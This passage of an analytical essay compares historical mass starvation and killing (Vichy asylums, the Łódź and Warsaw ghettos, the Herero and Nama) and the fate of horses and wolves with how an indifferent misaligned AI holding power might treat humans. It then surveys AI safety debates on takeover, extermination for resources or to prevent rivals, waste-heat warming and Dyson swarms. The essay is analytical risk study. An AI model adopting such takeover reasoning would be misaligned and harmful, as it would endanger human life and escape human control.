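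The circular counts against the charge of extermination, since a government that wanted its patients dead is unlikely to have given them more food. It also makes the refusal nine months earlier harder to defend, because France had more food in March 1942 than in December. The Allied landings in North Africa had cut off supplies from the colonies by then, yet the government still found some food for the asylums. Armand Ajzenberg, a later critic of von Bueltzingsloewen, accused Vichy of abandoning patients to death and thought it unimportant whether anyone had put this in writing. Azéma rejects Ajzenberg's book as unproven and regards Vichy's failings as secondary to German requisitions.

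The lesser charge of neglect fits the evidence better than Azéma allows. The state kept these people locked up on a ration nobody could live on for long, and officials refused requests for more food after psychiatrists reported the deaths. Until December 1942, this conduct was close to recklessness, Marcus's second degree.

### Two ghettos and two policies

German officials in occupied Poland disagreed openly about whether to starve the Jews they had confined or make them work. *The Origins of the Final Solution* (Browning, 2004) calls the two sides attritionists and productionists.

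The Germans had confined 164,000 Jews in Łódź and at first planned to sell them food in exchange for their remaining valuables, then deport them in August 1940. The deportation did not take place. By then 70 percent of the inhabitants had no money for food, and when food deliveries stopped for some days in September, no hidden valuables appeared. Hans Biebow, a coffee importer from Bremen who managed the ghetto, concluded that the Jews had nothing left and would have to work for their upkeep, and on October 18 the city's officials agreed.

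Biebow's deputy, Alexander Palfinger, wrote that the "rapid dying out" of the Jews was "a matter of total indifference, if not to say desirable", as long as it did not affect the German public. Before leaving for a job in Warsaw, he tried to order 144,000 eggs a week for the ghetto, apparently to make Biebow look soft on Jews.

In Warsaw, Palfinger took over the office that controlled what went into and out of the ghetto, which held 445,000 people at its peak. Officials there hardly delivered any food in December 1940 and January 1941. They said that hunger would force the inhabitants to give up hidden wealth. An economist, Rudolf Gater, then calculated that this wealth did not exist and set out the four remaining choices:

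- The government could subsidize the ghetto.
- It could accept the consequences of feeding people too little.
- It could put the inhabitants to productive work.
- It could let them trade with the rest of the city again.

Gater thought the first choice obviously undesirable and expected public health officials to block the last. The remaining choices were a ghetto that served to "liquidate" the Jews and one that supplied labor. He estimated that 60,000 people would have to work for outside customers to pay for everyone's food. In April 1941 Hans Frank, the governor of occupied central Poland, sided with Gater. Palfinger lost his post soon afterward.

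The new managers found they could not feed their workers. Monthly deaths in the Warsaw ghetto rose from just over 1,000 in February 1941 to 5,560 in August. The governor of the Warsaw district assured Adam Czerniakow, head of the ghetto's Jewish council, that he did not aim to starve the Jews, and asked him to have the corpses cleared off the streets because they made a bad impression.

In Łódź, an auditor found that the Germans were spending 23 pfennigs a day on each person's food, at most half the cost of feeding a prisoner. Biebow complained that workers were collapsing at their benches, but the people who wanted Jewish labor did not control the food. Frank and his counterpart in the west, Arthur Greiser, refused on principle to raise the rations, because they put Germans and even Poles first.

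According to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine Crimes in World War Two*, hunger and disease killed about 45,000 people in the Łódź ghetto and between 83,000 and 100,000 in Warsaw.

### How doctors came to applaud shooting

Fear of typhus made conditions in Warsaw worse at each stage. In 1940, German doctors pressed for a sealed ghetto to protect the troops and the city from infection. Overcrowding and hunger in the ghetto then caused the epidemic they feared, and people who slipped out to find food risked spreading it beyond the walls.

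In October 1941 about a hundred doctors met to discuss the problem. One of them, Professor Kudicke, pointed out that the best way to keep Jews in the ghetto was to feed them, but he thought nobody could do this. Jost Walbaum, Frank's chief of public health, replied that there were "only two ways": to condemn the Jews in the ghetto to die of hunger or to shoot them. He thought the result would be the same but that shooting was more intimidating, and according to the minutes, his audience applauded.

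On the same day that he refused a request for more food, Frank decreed the death penalty for leaving the ghetto. The Germans carried out the first executions in November. They added shooting to starvation because hungry people would not stay in the ghetto. Such escapes are the kind of damage that made neglect costly in the economic comparison described earlier.

### What did the ghetto managers intend?

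The historian Isaiah Trunk thought that reducing the number of Jews through poverty and epidemics was the "set task" of the German authorities. Browning disagrees. He argues that men carrying out a secret plan to kill people would not ask their superiors for more food for those people or boast of lowering the death rate. Michman (2024) calls this argument, which Browning first made in the 1980s, "a first crack in the entrenched view of the Nazi ghettos".

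The World Peace Foundation nevertheless classes the starvation in the ghettos as genocidal, and Fein likewise made Warsaw an example of genocide by attrition. These judgments conflict with Browning's less than they seem to, because they concern different officials. Biebow wanted living workers, but Greiser and Frank knew the rations were starving people in the ghettos and would not take food from anyone else to keep them alive. Biebow and his colleagues also did not object in principle to getting rid of the Jews. Browning describes them as maintaining the ghettos until Berlin relieved them of the problem.

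### Höppner's memo

On July 16, 1941, Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer in Poznań, sent Adolf Eichmann in Berlin a summary of ideas that officials in Greiser's office had been discussing. COJS's *The German “Final Solution,” 1941* reprints it in English. The officials proposed a single camp for 300,000 Jews near the coal mines, from which employers could draw workers. It would need fewer guards than the existing ghettos and reduce the danger of epidemics. The officials also wanted to sterilize the women.

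In the best-known passage, Höppner warned that it might be impossible to feed all the Jews that winter. He suggested that "the most humane solution" might be to use "some quick-working device" to kill those who could not work, and said this would be "more pleasant than to let them starve to death".

Höppner treated the shortage as unavoidable, though German officials had set the rations. Once he had ruled out feeding people, he could present killing them as a kindness. He proposed killing only those who could not work. He also reported as an obstacle that the official in charge of the Łódź region seemed unwilling to lose such a profitable ghetto. The labor ministry was said to pay six Reichsmarks for each employed Jew, who cost 80 pfennigs to keep.

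The memo recorded conversations, and Greiser had not yet given an opinion. In September, Höppner was still asking his superiors whether the Germans would allow deported peoples "a certain level of life" or eradicate them. But the Germans soon acted on the idea. On January 16, 1942, the first trainload of Jews left Łódź for Chełmno, where the SS killed them in vans with exhaust gas. Work continued in Biebow's ghetto, and by the spring of 1943 some 80,000 people, nearly everyone left there, had jobs.

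Browning finds that Hitler made his most radical decisions after great victories in the Soviet Union, in July 1941 and again that autumn, so it would be wrong to conclude that a shortage of food caused the change from starving people to gassing them.

The economic explanation fits Warsaw even less well. By early 1942 Germany needed labor badly, and exports from the Warsaw ghetto almost quadrupled between January and June. In May, monthly deaths in the ghetto fell below 4,000 for the first time in a year. The Germans began deporting the inhabitants to a death camp in July, just as the productionists' attempt to use the ghetto's labor was starting to succeed.

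Officials still used economic arguments. At the Wannsee conference in January 1942, Reinhard Heydrich of the SS coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews with the ministries. Frank's deputy asked him to begin in occupied Poland, claiming that most Jews there could not work and that they spread disease and traded on the black market. Heydrich planned to use labor as another way of killing. Jews who could work would build roads, and he expected many of them to die. The survivors would be the toughest, so he wanted them "dealt with appropriately".

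### The Herero and Nama

The Germans' war against the Herero and Nama went in the opposite direction, from killing to forced labor. The Herero, cattle herders in the colony of German South West Africa, rebelled in January 1904 and killed more than a hundred settlers and soldiers. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to negotiate and warned that the colony needed the Herero as cattle breeders and laborers. The government in Berlin gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha instead.

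On August 11, 1904, Trotha tried to surround the Herero and destroy their forces at the Waterberg, a plateau in the north of the colony. Many thousands broke through with their families and cattle and fled into the Omaheke, a dry region on the edge of the Kalahari. The Germans chased them from waterhole to waterhole and then guarded the desert's edge. Thirst probably killed more of them than bullets did. The German General Staff's official history of the war described the desert as finishing what German weapons had begun.

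Trotha issued his extermination order on October 2. It directed his troops to shoot every Herero man found within the German borders, armed or not, and to stop taking in women and children. He told the soldiers to fire over the heads of the women and children to make them run, which in practice meant back toward the desert. Two days later he told the General Staff that he could not feed the women and children, that most of them were sick and might infect his men, and that he thought it better for the whole Herero people to perish.

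The historian Isabel Hull argues that Trotha's army slid into extermination because it had failed to win the decisive battle its doctrine required and kept pursuing total victory by other means. Other historians think Trotha meant to destroy the Herero from the start. Either way, he gave the order when the Herero could no longer threaten him much.

Trotha's superiors withdrew the order in December. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, sympathized with Trotha's aim but did not think Trotha had the means to achieve it. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the emperor that the order was un-Christian and impossible to carry out, that the colony's economy needed African workers, and that the policy would damage Germany's reputation abroad.

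The survivors went to concentration camps, and the army put them to work on railways and harbors or hired them out to companies. The Nama, who lived farther south, had joined the war in October 1904 and fought on in small bands. Those who surrendered also went to the camps. By the army's own count, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners, or 45 percent, had died by March 1907.

The worst camp was on Shark Island, a cold, windswept rock off the port of Lüderitz. Officials kept Nama prisoners there because they feared that escapees would restart the war. Of 1,795 people sent there from September 1906, 1,032 were dead by April 1907, when a new commander, Ludwig von Estorff, moved the survivors to the mainland.

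The demand for labor helped to end the shooting, but the prisoners still did not get enough food or blankets. Their employers had not paid for them and could ask the army for more, much as farmers who leased convicts in California could replace a worker who died. A 1911 census counted about 15,000 Herero in the colony, down from perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 before the war, and roughly half of the prewar Nama population of 20,000. By then the settlers were short of workers. The government had made Africans carry passes and forbidden them to own land or cattle without permission, so that they would have to take jobs on German farms.

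### Why officials changed their methods

| Population | Change | When | Main pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patients | From gas to hunger and drugs | August 1941 | Publicity |
| French patients | From refusing extra food to granting it | December 1942 | Psychiatrists' protests; a new minister |
| Warsaw ghetto | From starvation to labor, on paper | April–May 1941 | Cost; labor |
| Warsaw ghetto | Shooting added to starvation | October 1941 | Fear of typhus |
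| Łódź ghetto | From hunger to gas for those unfit to work | January 1942 | Orders from Berlin; cost of food |
| Herero | From battle to the desert and an order to shoot | August–October 1904 | Failure to win outright; fear of disease; cost of food |
| Herero | From shooting to labor camps | December 1904 | Impracticality; labor; reputation |

Demand for labor was the most common reason for keeping people alive, but it usually came late. Browning notes that more than two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German hands by April 1942, when Germany discovered that it needed the rest as workers. Officials also used people's ability to work to decide whom to kill or starve first, as the Bavarian ministry and Höppner both did.

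Fear of disease led the Germans to build walls and then to shoot people who climbed over them. It never led them to feed people properly, although their own doctors knew that hunger spread typhus. In the Omaheke, fear of disease gave Trotha a reason to turn away women and children.

Publicity changed the method in Germany because Hitler needed the support of German Catholics during the war, but he did not need the support of the people of Belgrade. In the autumn of 1941 German soldiers and police shot almost all the Jewish men in Serbia. They held the women, children and old people in a camp at Semlin, across the river from Belgrade and in full view of it. In March 1942 Berlin sent a gas van, which drove through the middle of the city with close to a hundred people dying inside on each trip. An indifferent AI that did not need anyone's goodwill would have as little reason to hide what it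 was doing.

The van also made it possible to kill the camp's inmates with few men. The army would not shoot women and children to fill its reprisal quotas, and local officials complained that the camp was a burden. Apart from the camp guards, the gassing took two drivers, seven Serbian prisoners to bury the dead and four policemen to watch those prisoners. The gassing killed perhaps 7,300 people in about two months.

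## Horses and wild animals as comparisons

The settlers, landlords and officials who decided whether other people lived or died nearly always had feelings about them, such as contempt, fear or pity. An indifferent AI would have no such feelings, so people's treatment of animals may be a closer guide to its behavior. Farmers kept horses for their labor and then stopped needing it. Most wild animals never worked for people, and most people rarely think about them.

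### What happened to working horses

American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and 3 million by 1959, a fall of 88 percent. The table gives the census counts from *Horses and Mules*, a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publication.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.6 million | – |
| 1910 | 24.1 million | +12% |
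| 1920 | 25.2 million | +5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −61% |

Engines replaced horses in towns first. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) reports that the number of horses not kept on farms fell from 3.2 million in 1910 to 1.7 million in 1920. *The Horse and Mule Outlook* (Frame, 1927) reports that the number of tractors on farms more than tripled between 1920 and 1927. Between 1919 and 1927 the number of farm horses fell by more than a quarter, but the number of mules rose from 5.0 million to 5.7 million. Mules worked mainly in the South, where cotton farmers still used few tractors and needed mules.

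The early decline in farm horses and mules came mostly from farmers breeding fewer animals. Their number fell by 2.9 million between 1920 and 1925. *The Horse Situation*, published in Minnesota Farm Management Service Notes in April 1926, shows that animals under two years old accounted for 1.7 million of this. The number of these young animals halved, while the number of mature animals fell by only 5.6 percent. Farmers were responding to prices. The price of a horse fell from $146 in 1910 to $76 in 1924, and a colt took about four years to reach working age.

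A rough calculation supports this explanation. If horses live for fifteen years on average, about 67 in every 1,000 die each year, and farmers must raise that many foals to keep the number steady. In 1926 they raised about 34 per 1,000 horses. The shortage of foals alone would have reduced the number of horses by about 3 percent a year, which is close to the actual decline in the mid-1920s. The number could therefore have fallen this fast without farmers killing many healthy horses early, although the fifteen-year average may already include old horses that their owners shot or sold for slaughter.

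Slaughter became more important in the 1940s. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, compared the yearly fall in the number of horses and mules on farms with the number that federally inspected plants killed for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. The number killed equaled 6 percent of the fall in 1940 and averaged about 40 percent from 1948 to 1958. From 1940 to 1958, the plants killed about 3.4 million animals, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million.

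These percentages are shares of the fall in numbers, not of all deaths. Mares were still having foals, so more animals died than the fall suggests, and slaughter would make up a smaller share of deaths. But the count omits horses that owners shot themselves or sold to other slaughterhouses, and including them would make the share larger.

Many farmers kept horses they hardly used. In 1956, two thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days that year. Horses had always been expensive to keep. In Minnesota in the 1920s, the four work horses on a typical farm ate the produce of eighteen acres, about 14 percent of its improved land. Frame advised Missouri farmers that it would not pay to feed surplus horses through the winter in the hope of a better spring price.

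Unclaimed horses on the western range fared worse. *The Vanishing "Cayuse"*, a newspaper item, quotes the USDA statistician C. L. Harlan on these animals, which had no value for riding or work. Most states let local authorities round up and sell them, and slaughterhouses turned many into chicken feed and dog biscuits.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares infer from horses

Some people cite horses when discussing human wages after automation, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite them when discussing human survival. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. They think it would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. Some of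 the surviving horses still had work, and others had owners who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans would survive only if AI systems found them useful or cared about them. They expect neither, and argue that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

The census figures confirm the size of the fall, and the later history supports their account of why some horses survived. Thoroughbred breeding grew steadily from the 1920s, while farm horses were disappearing, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report 2023* (2023). The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023) puts the number of horses in the United States in 2023 at 6.65 million, more than twice the 1959 figure, though the farm census missed horses kept off farms. An older survey, summarized in US Equestrian's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever*, estimated that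 owners used 3.9 million of the country's 9.2 million horses for recreation and 2.7 million for showing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also write of a "massive upsurge in death", which is harder to support. In the early 1920s, a drop in births accounted for the largest part of the decline in horse numbers. Slaughter rose steeply later, after much of the decline had happened.

Farmers reduced the number of horses by breeding fewer mares, which was the gentlest part of the horses' decline. An indifferent AI could not easily do the same to humans, because people decide for themselves whether to have children. A decline through fewer births would also be slow, since most people alive today would still be alive in thirty years even if nobody had another child. To clear their land sooner, an AI would have to move them, kill them or let them starve.

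### Wild animals and the places they live

The best-known measure of change in wild animal populations is the Living Planet Index, which the conservation organization WWF updated in October 2026 in its *Living Planet Report 2026*. It shows an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022 across populations of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, warns that this does not mean that 73 percent of animals have disappeared. The index averages the rates of change of 35,803 populations, so steep declines in a few of them can lower the average substantially.

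Suppose there were only two populations of 100 animals each, and one fell to 5 while the other grew to 150. The geometric mean of the two changes is √(0.05 × 1.5), or about 0.27, an average decline of 73 percent. But the total fell only from 200 to 155. In the actual data, half of the populations were declining, 43 percent were growing and the rest were stable.

People reduce wild populations mainly by converting habitat into fields and pasture (resource diversion) and by taking the animals directly. In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) compared these two causes with pollution, climate change and invasive species. They screened more than 45,000 studies, used 163 that had compared at least two of the five causes, and ranked the causes by how their effects compared with each other in those studies.

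Changes in the use of land and sea ranked first overall among the causes of the losses. Direct taking, which includes hunting, fishing, logging and the wildlife trade, ranked second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Changed land use was clearly the top cause on land, while direct taking ranked first at sea. The method ranks the causes but does not measure each one's share of the losses. Nearly 30 percent of the individual comparisons went against the overall order.

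Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss*, examined 3,129 vertebrate populations. Direct taking threatened 30.6 percent of them and habitat loss 27.2 percent, while 20 percent faced no recorded threat. These percentages measure how common each threat is, not how many animals it kills. Populations that faced only direct taking shrank by an average of 0.85 percent a year, and those that faced only habitat loss shrank by 0.42 percent. Invasive species were associated with an average decline of 6 percent a year, and disease with a decline of 4.6 percent. The uncertainty is large enough that any of these average declines could actually be growth.

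Direct taking of wild animals is about as common and as damaging as taking their habitat, so neither study shows that habitat loss is the main way people harm them. But people hunt and fish mostly because they want meat, skins or something else to sell. Animals killed for these reasons are useful to the people who kill them, so they are a poor match for a population no longer needed. Most of the other harm is probably a by-product of farming, building and trade. Even invasive species and diseases often spread because people ship goods and livestock around the world.

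### Wolves

American ranchers wanted wolves dead because wolves ate their animals. The federal Biological Survey's *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves* gave ranchers' "enormous losses" and the destruction of game as the reasons for studying wolves. In 1921 USDA's *Freeing the Range Country of Predatory Wild Animals* estimated that each wolf destroyed $1,000 worth of livestock a year, more than the price of ten farm horses. The estimate came from the agency that ran the hunting, so it may be too high.

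The government employed about 350 professional hunters. According to USDA's *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals* (1921), they had killed 156,150 predators since 1915, most of them coyotes. Officials targeted predators whether or not they had attacked livestock. A 1920 report on predator control in New Mexico, quoted by the National Wildlife Federation, called for organized effort "until the last animal is taken". By mid-century, government campaigns had wiped out nearly all the gray wolves in the 48 contiguous states, and PBS's *Wolf Wars* mentions only a small population left in Minnesota and Michigan. The settlers of Round Valley had reasoned similarly about the Yuki, treating every one of them as a future thief.

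Wolves later recovered in some regions because public attitudes changed. In *The Practices of Wolf Persecution, Protection, and Restoration*, Musiani and Paquet (2004) conclude that a society's values ultimately determine whether a species like the wolf survives. Where people value livestock or big-game hunting, officials and private citizens have continued to kill wolves.

### How well the pattern holds

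These cases suggest that people take animals' habitat for other purposes and kill the animals that interfere with those purposes. Some of the human cases also fit this pattern. The Beothuk mostly kept away from settlers and starved after losing the coast, while settlers shot the Yuki, who ate the settlers' cattle.

The pattern fits the oceans badly, because people kill fish that do not interfere with anyone. It also fails for some animals that do interfere. Tigers kill livestock and sometimes people, but *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"* reports that the number of wild tigers has risen by more than 70 percent in the past 15 years. Governments and conservationists protect tigers because they value them. The pattern therefore describes people's behavior best when they have no use for a species and do not care about it. These conditions also define the problem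 for humans facing an indifferent AI.

Animals that interfere with people are not always exterminated. Coyotes survived the campaign that nearly eliminated wolves, and they are still common. Their survival is only limited reassurance, because a stronger party with more effective methods might have exterminated them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike horses, humans own property, vote and have weapons. Property and votes could protect people while AI systems still operated under human laws, but not once an AI could ignore the courts. Weapons could deter an AI that stood to lose something in a fight. Against an AI strong enough to win, they would only make humans a more serious nuisance than wolves were to ranchers, because humans could threaten to shut the AI down.

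People also care about animals to some degree. They pass laws against cruelty, set aside parks and keep horses for pleasure. If they had cared only about profit, there might be no wild tigers and few horses. An indifferent AI would make no such efforts for humans, so the comparison is too optimistic on this point.

Many animals survive without human care because they live where people have found nothing worth taking. In the study by Capdevila and colleagues, populations without a recorded threat grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year, though this figure is also very uncertain. Some humans might survive an indifferent AI in the same way, if it left enough farmland and water alone.

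Of the differences between humans and wild animals, the ability to bargain could help humans most. A rancher who wanted no losses had to kill wolves or keep them out, because a wolf cannot promise to leave sheep alone. People can agree to hand over their weapons and stay away from power stations. If an AI could check that they kept their word, it would have less reason to kill them than ranchers had to kill wolves.

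Such an agreement would not by itself stop the AI from taking people's land. To keep their land, people would need to have something the AI wanted or be able to harm it. Unlike an animal, Big Bear could negotiate with the Canadian government, but he had little to offer once the bison were gone.

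## Arguments about an AI that already holds power

Suppose that misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, have seized effectively all power from humans. Suppose also that they are indifferent to humans and can run mines, power plants and factories without human workers. People would have even less to offer them than Big Bear had to offer after the bison were gone. Nobody has observed such systems, so predictions about them rest on physics and on reasoning about what they would gain from each option. A few AI safety researchers have worked through that reasoning, mostly in blog posts and comments. They disagree about how many people would die, and about whether the AI systems would kill people or only take the resources people need to live.

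### Why an indifferent AI might end human life

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI might kill people because it could use the resources they live on and because they could build another AI to compete with it.

Soares introduces the argument about resources with Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Human bodies would be a very small part of what the AI could take, and taking the other resources could cause by-product deaths. The AI could burn forests for fuel, or surround the sun with a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical fleet of orbiting collectors that would capture most of the sun's light and cause Earth to freeze.

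Soares argues that an indifferent AI would burn Earth's forests whenever they yielded more energy than it took to harvest them, even though the biosphere holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe. The AI could collect the sun's energy as well, so it would not have to choose between the two. Soares recalls that burning a square meter of biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. On that figure, burning all life on Earth would release about as much energy as the planet receives from the sun in ten days.

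A superintelligent AI might kill people to prevent competition, since people who have built one such AI could build another. Even if humans alone were no threat to the first AI, the second could be. Soares thinks actively killing people would be easier than watching all of them closely enough to stop every attempt.

Soares thinks either fear of a rival or demand for resources would be reason enough for an AI to cause human extinction, but the two motives would probably operate at different times. Fear of a rival is greatest just after a takeover, when the AI has the least industry and the most to lose. Demand for resources grows with the AI's industry and might take years to become lethal.

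When Soares summarizes the danger, he usually puts death as a by-product first. In Clearer Thinking's 2025 interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, he says that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Soares and Yudkowsky likewise write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, that the AI will most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

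### How industry could overheat the planet

The following calculation illustrates how industry could kill people unintentionally. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows how large an AI's industry would grow before it moved into space.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives world energy demand as 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth absorbs some 6,000 times as much power from sunlight, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and the planet has to radiate that heat into space along with the heat from the sun. It can radiate more only by getting warmer.

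The power a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If waste heat adds a fraction x to the sunlight that Earth absorbs, a formula that Balbi and Lingam (2024) derive in *Waste Heat and Habitability* gives a warming of

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15°C). After nine doublings, energy use would be 512 times what it is today, or 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is 8.5 percent of absorbed sunlight, so x is 0.085 and the planet warms by 5.9 degrees.

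| Doublings of energy use | Power (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5% | 0.4°C |
| 7 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2% | 1.5°C |
| 9 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 8.5% | 5.9°C |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 17% | 11.5°C |
| 12 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 68% | 40°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of about 6 degrees might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 degrees could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 degrees, the planet could start to lose its water to space. The formula leaves out atmospheric changes that a hotter climate would bring, so the real warming would probably be greater.

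Most of the warming would come from the last few doublings. The first seven would warm the planet about as much as a few decades of greenhouse gas emissions do, and three more would make much of the planet unlivable.

How long nine doublings would take depends on what the AI can build. World energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1964, and at that rate nine doublings would take nearly 300 years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In a more technical article, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he puts the shortest possible doubling time at four to eight months. If energy use grew as fast as output, nine doublings would take about nine years at the first rate and three to six years at the second.

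These figures assume that the AI starts with as much industry as the whole world has today. If it started with a hundredth of that, it would need about seven more doublings, which would delay the deaths by only about seven years at one doubling a year.

Solar power would reduce the heating, since sunlight that falls on a panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam estimate that perfectly efficient black panels would add only about 30 percent as much heat as a nuclear plant of the same output. But to supply 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts at 20 percent efficiency, the AI would have to cover about 30 percent of Earth's surface with panels, roughly the area of all the continents, so people would lose their farms before they suffered from the heat.

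An AI could avoid both problems by building in space. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) argues that waste heat would force it to, because it can keep adding surfaces to radiate heat in orbit but not on Earth. People's survival could then depend on how early the AI moved. If it left after seven doublings, the heat alone would kill few people. But machines can tolerate more heat than people, so an indifferent AI would have no particular reason to leave before Earth became too hot for humans.

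Moving into space would also lead to the Dyson swarm. Drescher describes a plan by Armstrong and Sandberg in which self-replicating machinery takes Mercury apart in 31 years to make the swarm's collectors. Sunlight on Earth would barely change for the first 27 years. Most of the loss would come in the last two or three years, after which plants would stop growing and the surface would freeze within months.

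### What it would cost to spare people

In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and thinks this is a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson swarm. But he puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 percent, not 99 percent. A large part of his argument is his estimate that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

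People need little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use 8 × 10¹¹ watts. After nine doublings, industry would use nearly 13,000 times as much. Farming is less efficient, because crops store only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them, and it takes up about a third of the world's land. But if machines made food from electricity and turned a tenth of the energy into calories, feeding everyone would take 8 × 10¹² watts, less than a thousandth of what industry would then be using.

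The same 8 × 10¹² watts would be 40 percent of the energy the world uses today. If the AI took the farmland early on, replacing the food would be a heavy burden, and leaving people their farms would mean giving up a third of the land. Sparing people therefore takes the largest share of the AI's resources in the first years after a takeover.

Over the long run, an AI that kept Earth livable would lose resources mostly through delay. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies that the AI could reach if it left today will be out of reach if it leaves later. If, as a simplification, the resources within reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, waiting a month would lose the AI about one part in 120 billion of them. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

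Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, agrees in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and would cost it well under a billionth of its eventual resources. The AI could do it more cheaply by moving people into shelters and letting the oceans boil than by preserving the Earth. It could save still more by scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs, perhaps for a trillionth of its resources. (Greenblatt counts this as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.)

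Leaving Earth its sunlight would also take very little of the swarm's energy. Drescher calculates that keeping a ring clear of collectors all the way around Earth's orbit would reduce the swarm's output by about 0.004 percent. If each collector could move aside as it crossed the line between the sun and the Earth, the loss would fall to about one part in two billion. The collectors would then need engines, and someone would have to keep removing broken collectors that drifted into the way.

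Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence could spare Earth by giving up a tiny share of its resources, but he does not conclude that it would. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he compares asking it for Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Both requests are for the same fraction of the total, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would refuse.

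### Whether a slight concern would be enough

Christiano thinks sparing humans would take so few resources that even a very slight preference for doing so would be enough. People willingly spend more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on many causes, including animal welfare and respect for gods they do not believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care about humans at all. An AI might also spare people because others would compensate it for doing so, such as an alien civilization it expected to meet later.

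This reply does not help people who face a truly indifferent AI, which would have no reason to give up even a billionth of the universe unless someone else compensated it. Christiano's objection is really that a misaligned AI might not be indifferent. Soares made the same point, with some exasperation, when other readers joined in. He had set out to explain only why an AI that did not care about people would kill them, and had left the question of whether it would care to other writings.

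Soares's brief answer was that an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved copy instead of keeping the people who exist. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website, that an AI's preferences would distort one another. For example, people who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat other animals alive, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might alter them in the same way.

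They also argue that a wish to help people can go wrong in many ways. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. People survive in many of these examples, at least for a while, so the examples are better evidence that the future would be bad than that everyone would die.

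Whether slight concern saves lives also depends on its form. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay imagined an AI that counts each human killed as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. It would not kill them to get the solar system, which has only one star. But a large galaxy contains more than a hundred billion stars, so if a month's delay put one such galaxy permanently out of reach, the AI would kill them rather than wait. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people would accept the same loss without difficulty.

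So it is not enough to know that keeping people alive would take only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources. Greenblatt acknowledges that the result depends on the AI's exact preferences. The people most optimistic about slight concern seem to be thinking of an AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources, roughly as a rich person budgets for charity.

### War between AI systems and fear of humans

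Christiano thinks three other causes of death are more likely than pure indifference, and that the most likely of them is war between AI systems. If a single system holds all power, growing a few days faster gains it almost nothing in the long run. But a system at war could lose everything to a rival that grew faster, and might take people's food and energy to keep up. The resulting deaths would be lethal neglect, and they could happen even if each system would have preferred to spare people.

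The same pressure exists without open war. Binder, interviewed about his research in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, argues that competition makes any restraint on growth unstable. If one of ten AI systems slowed down to keep the climate livable, the other nine could overtake it and heat the planet anyway. Soares does not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single system would quickly gain a decisive advantage.

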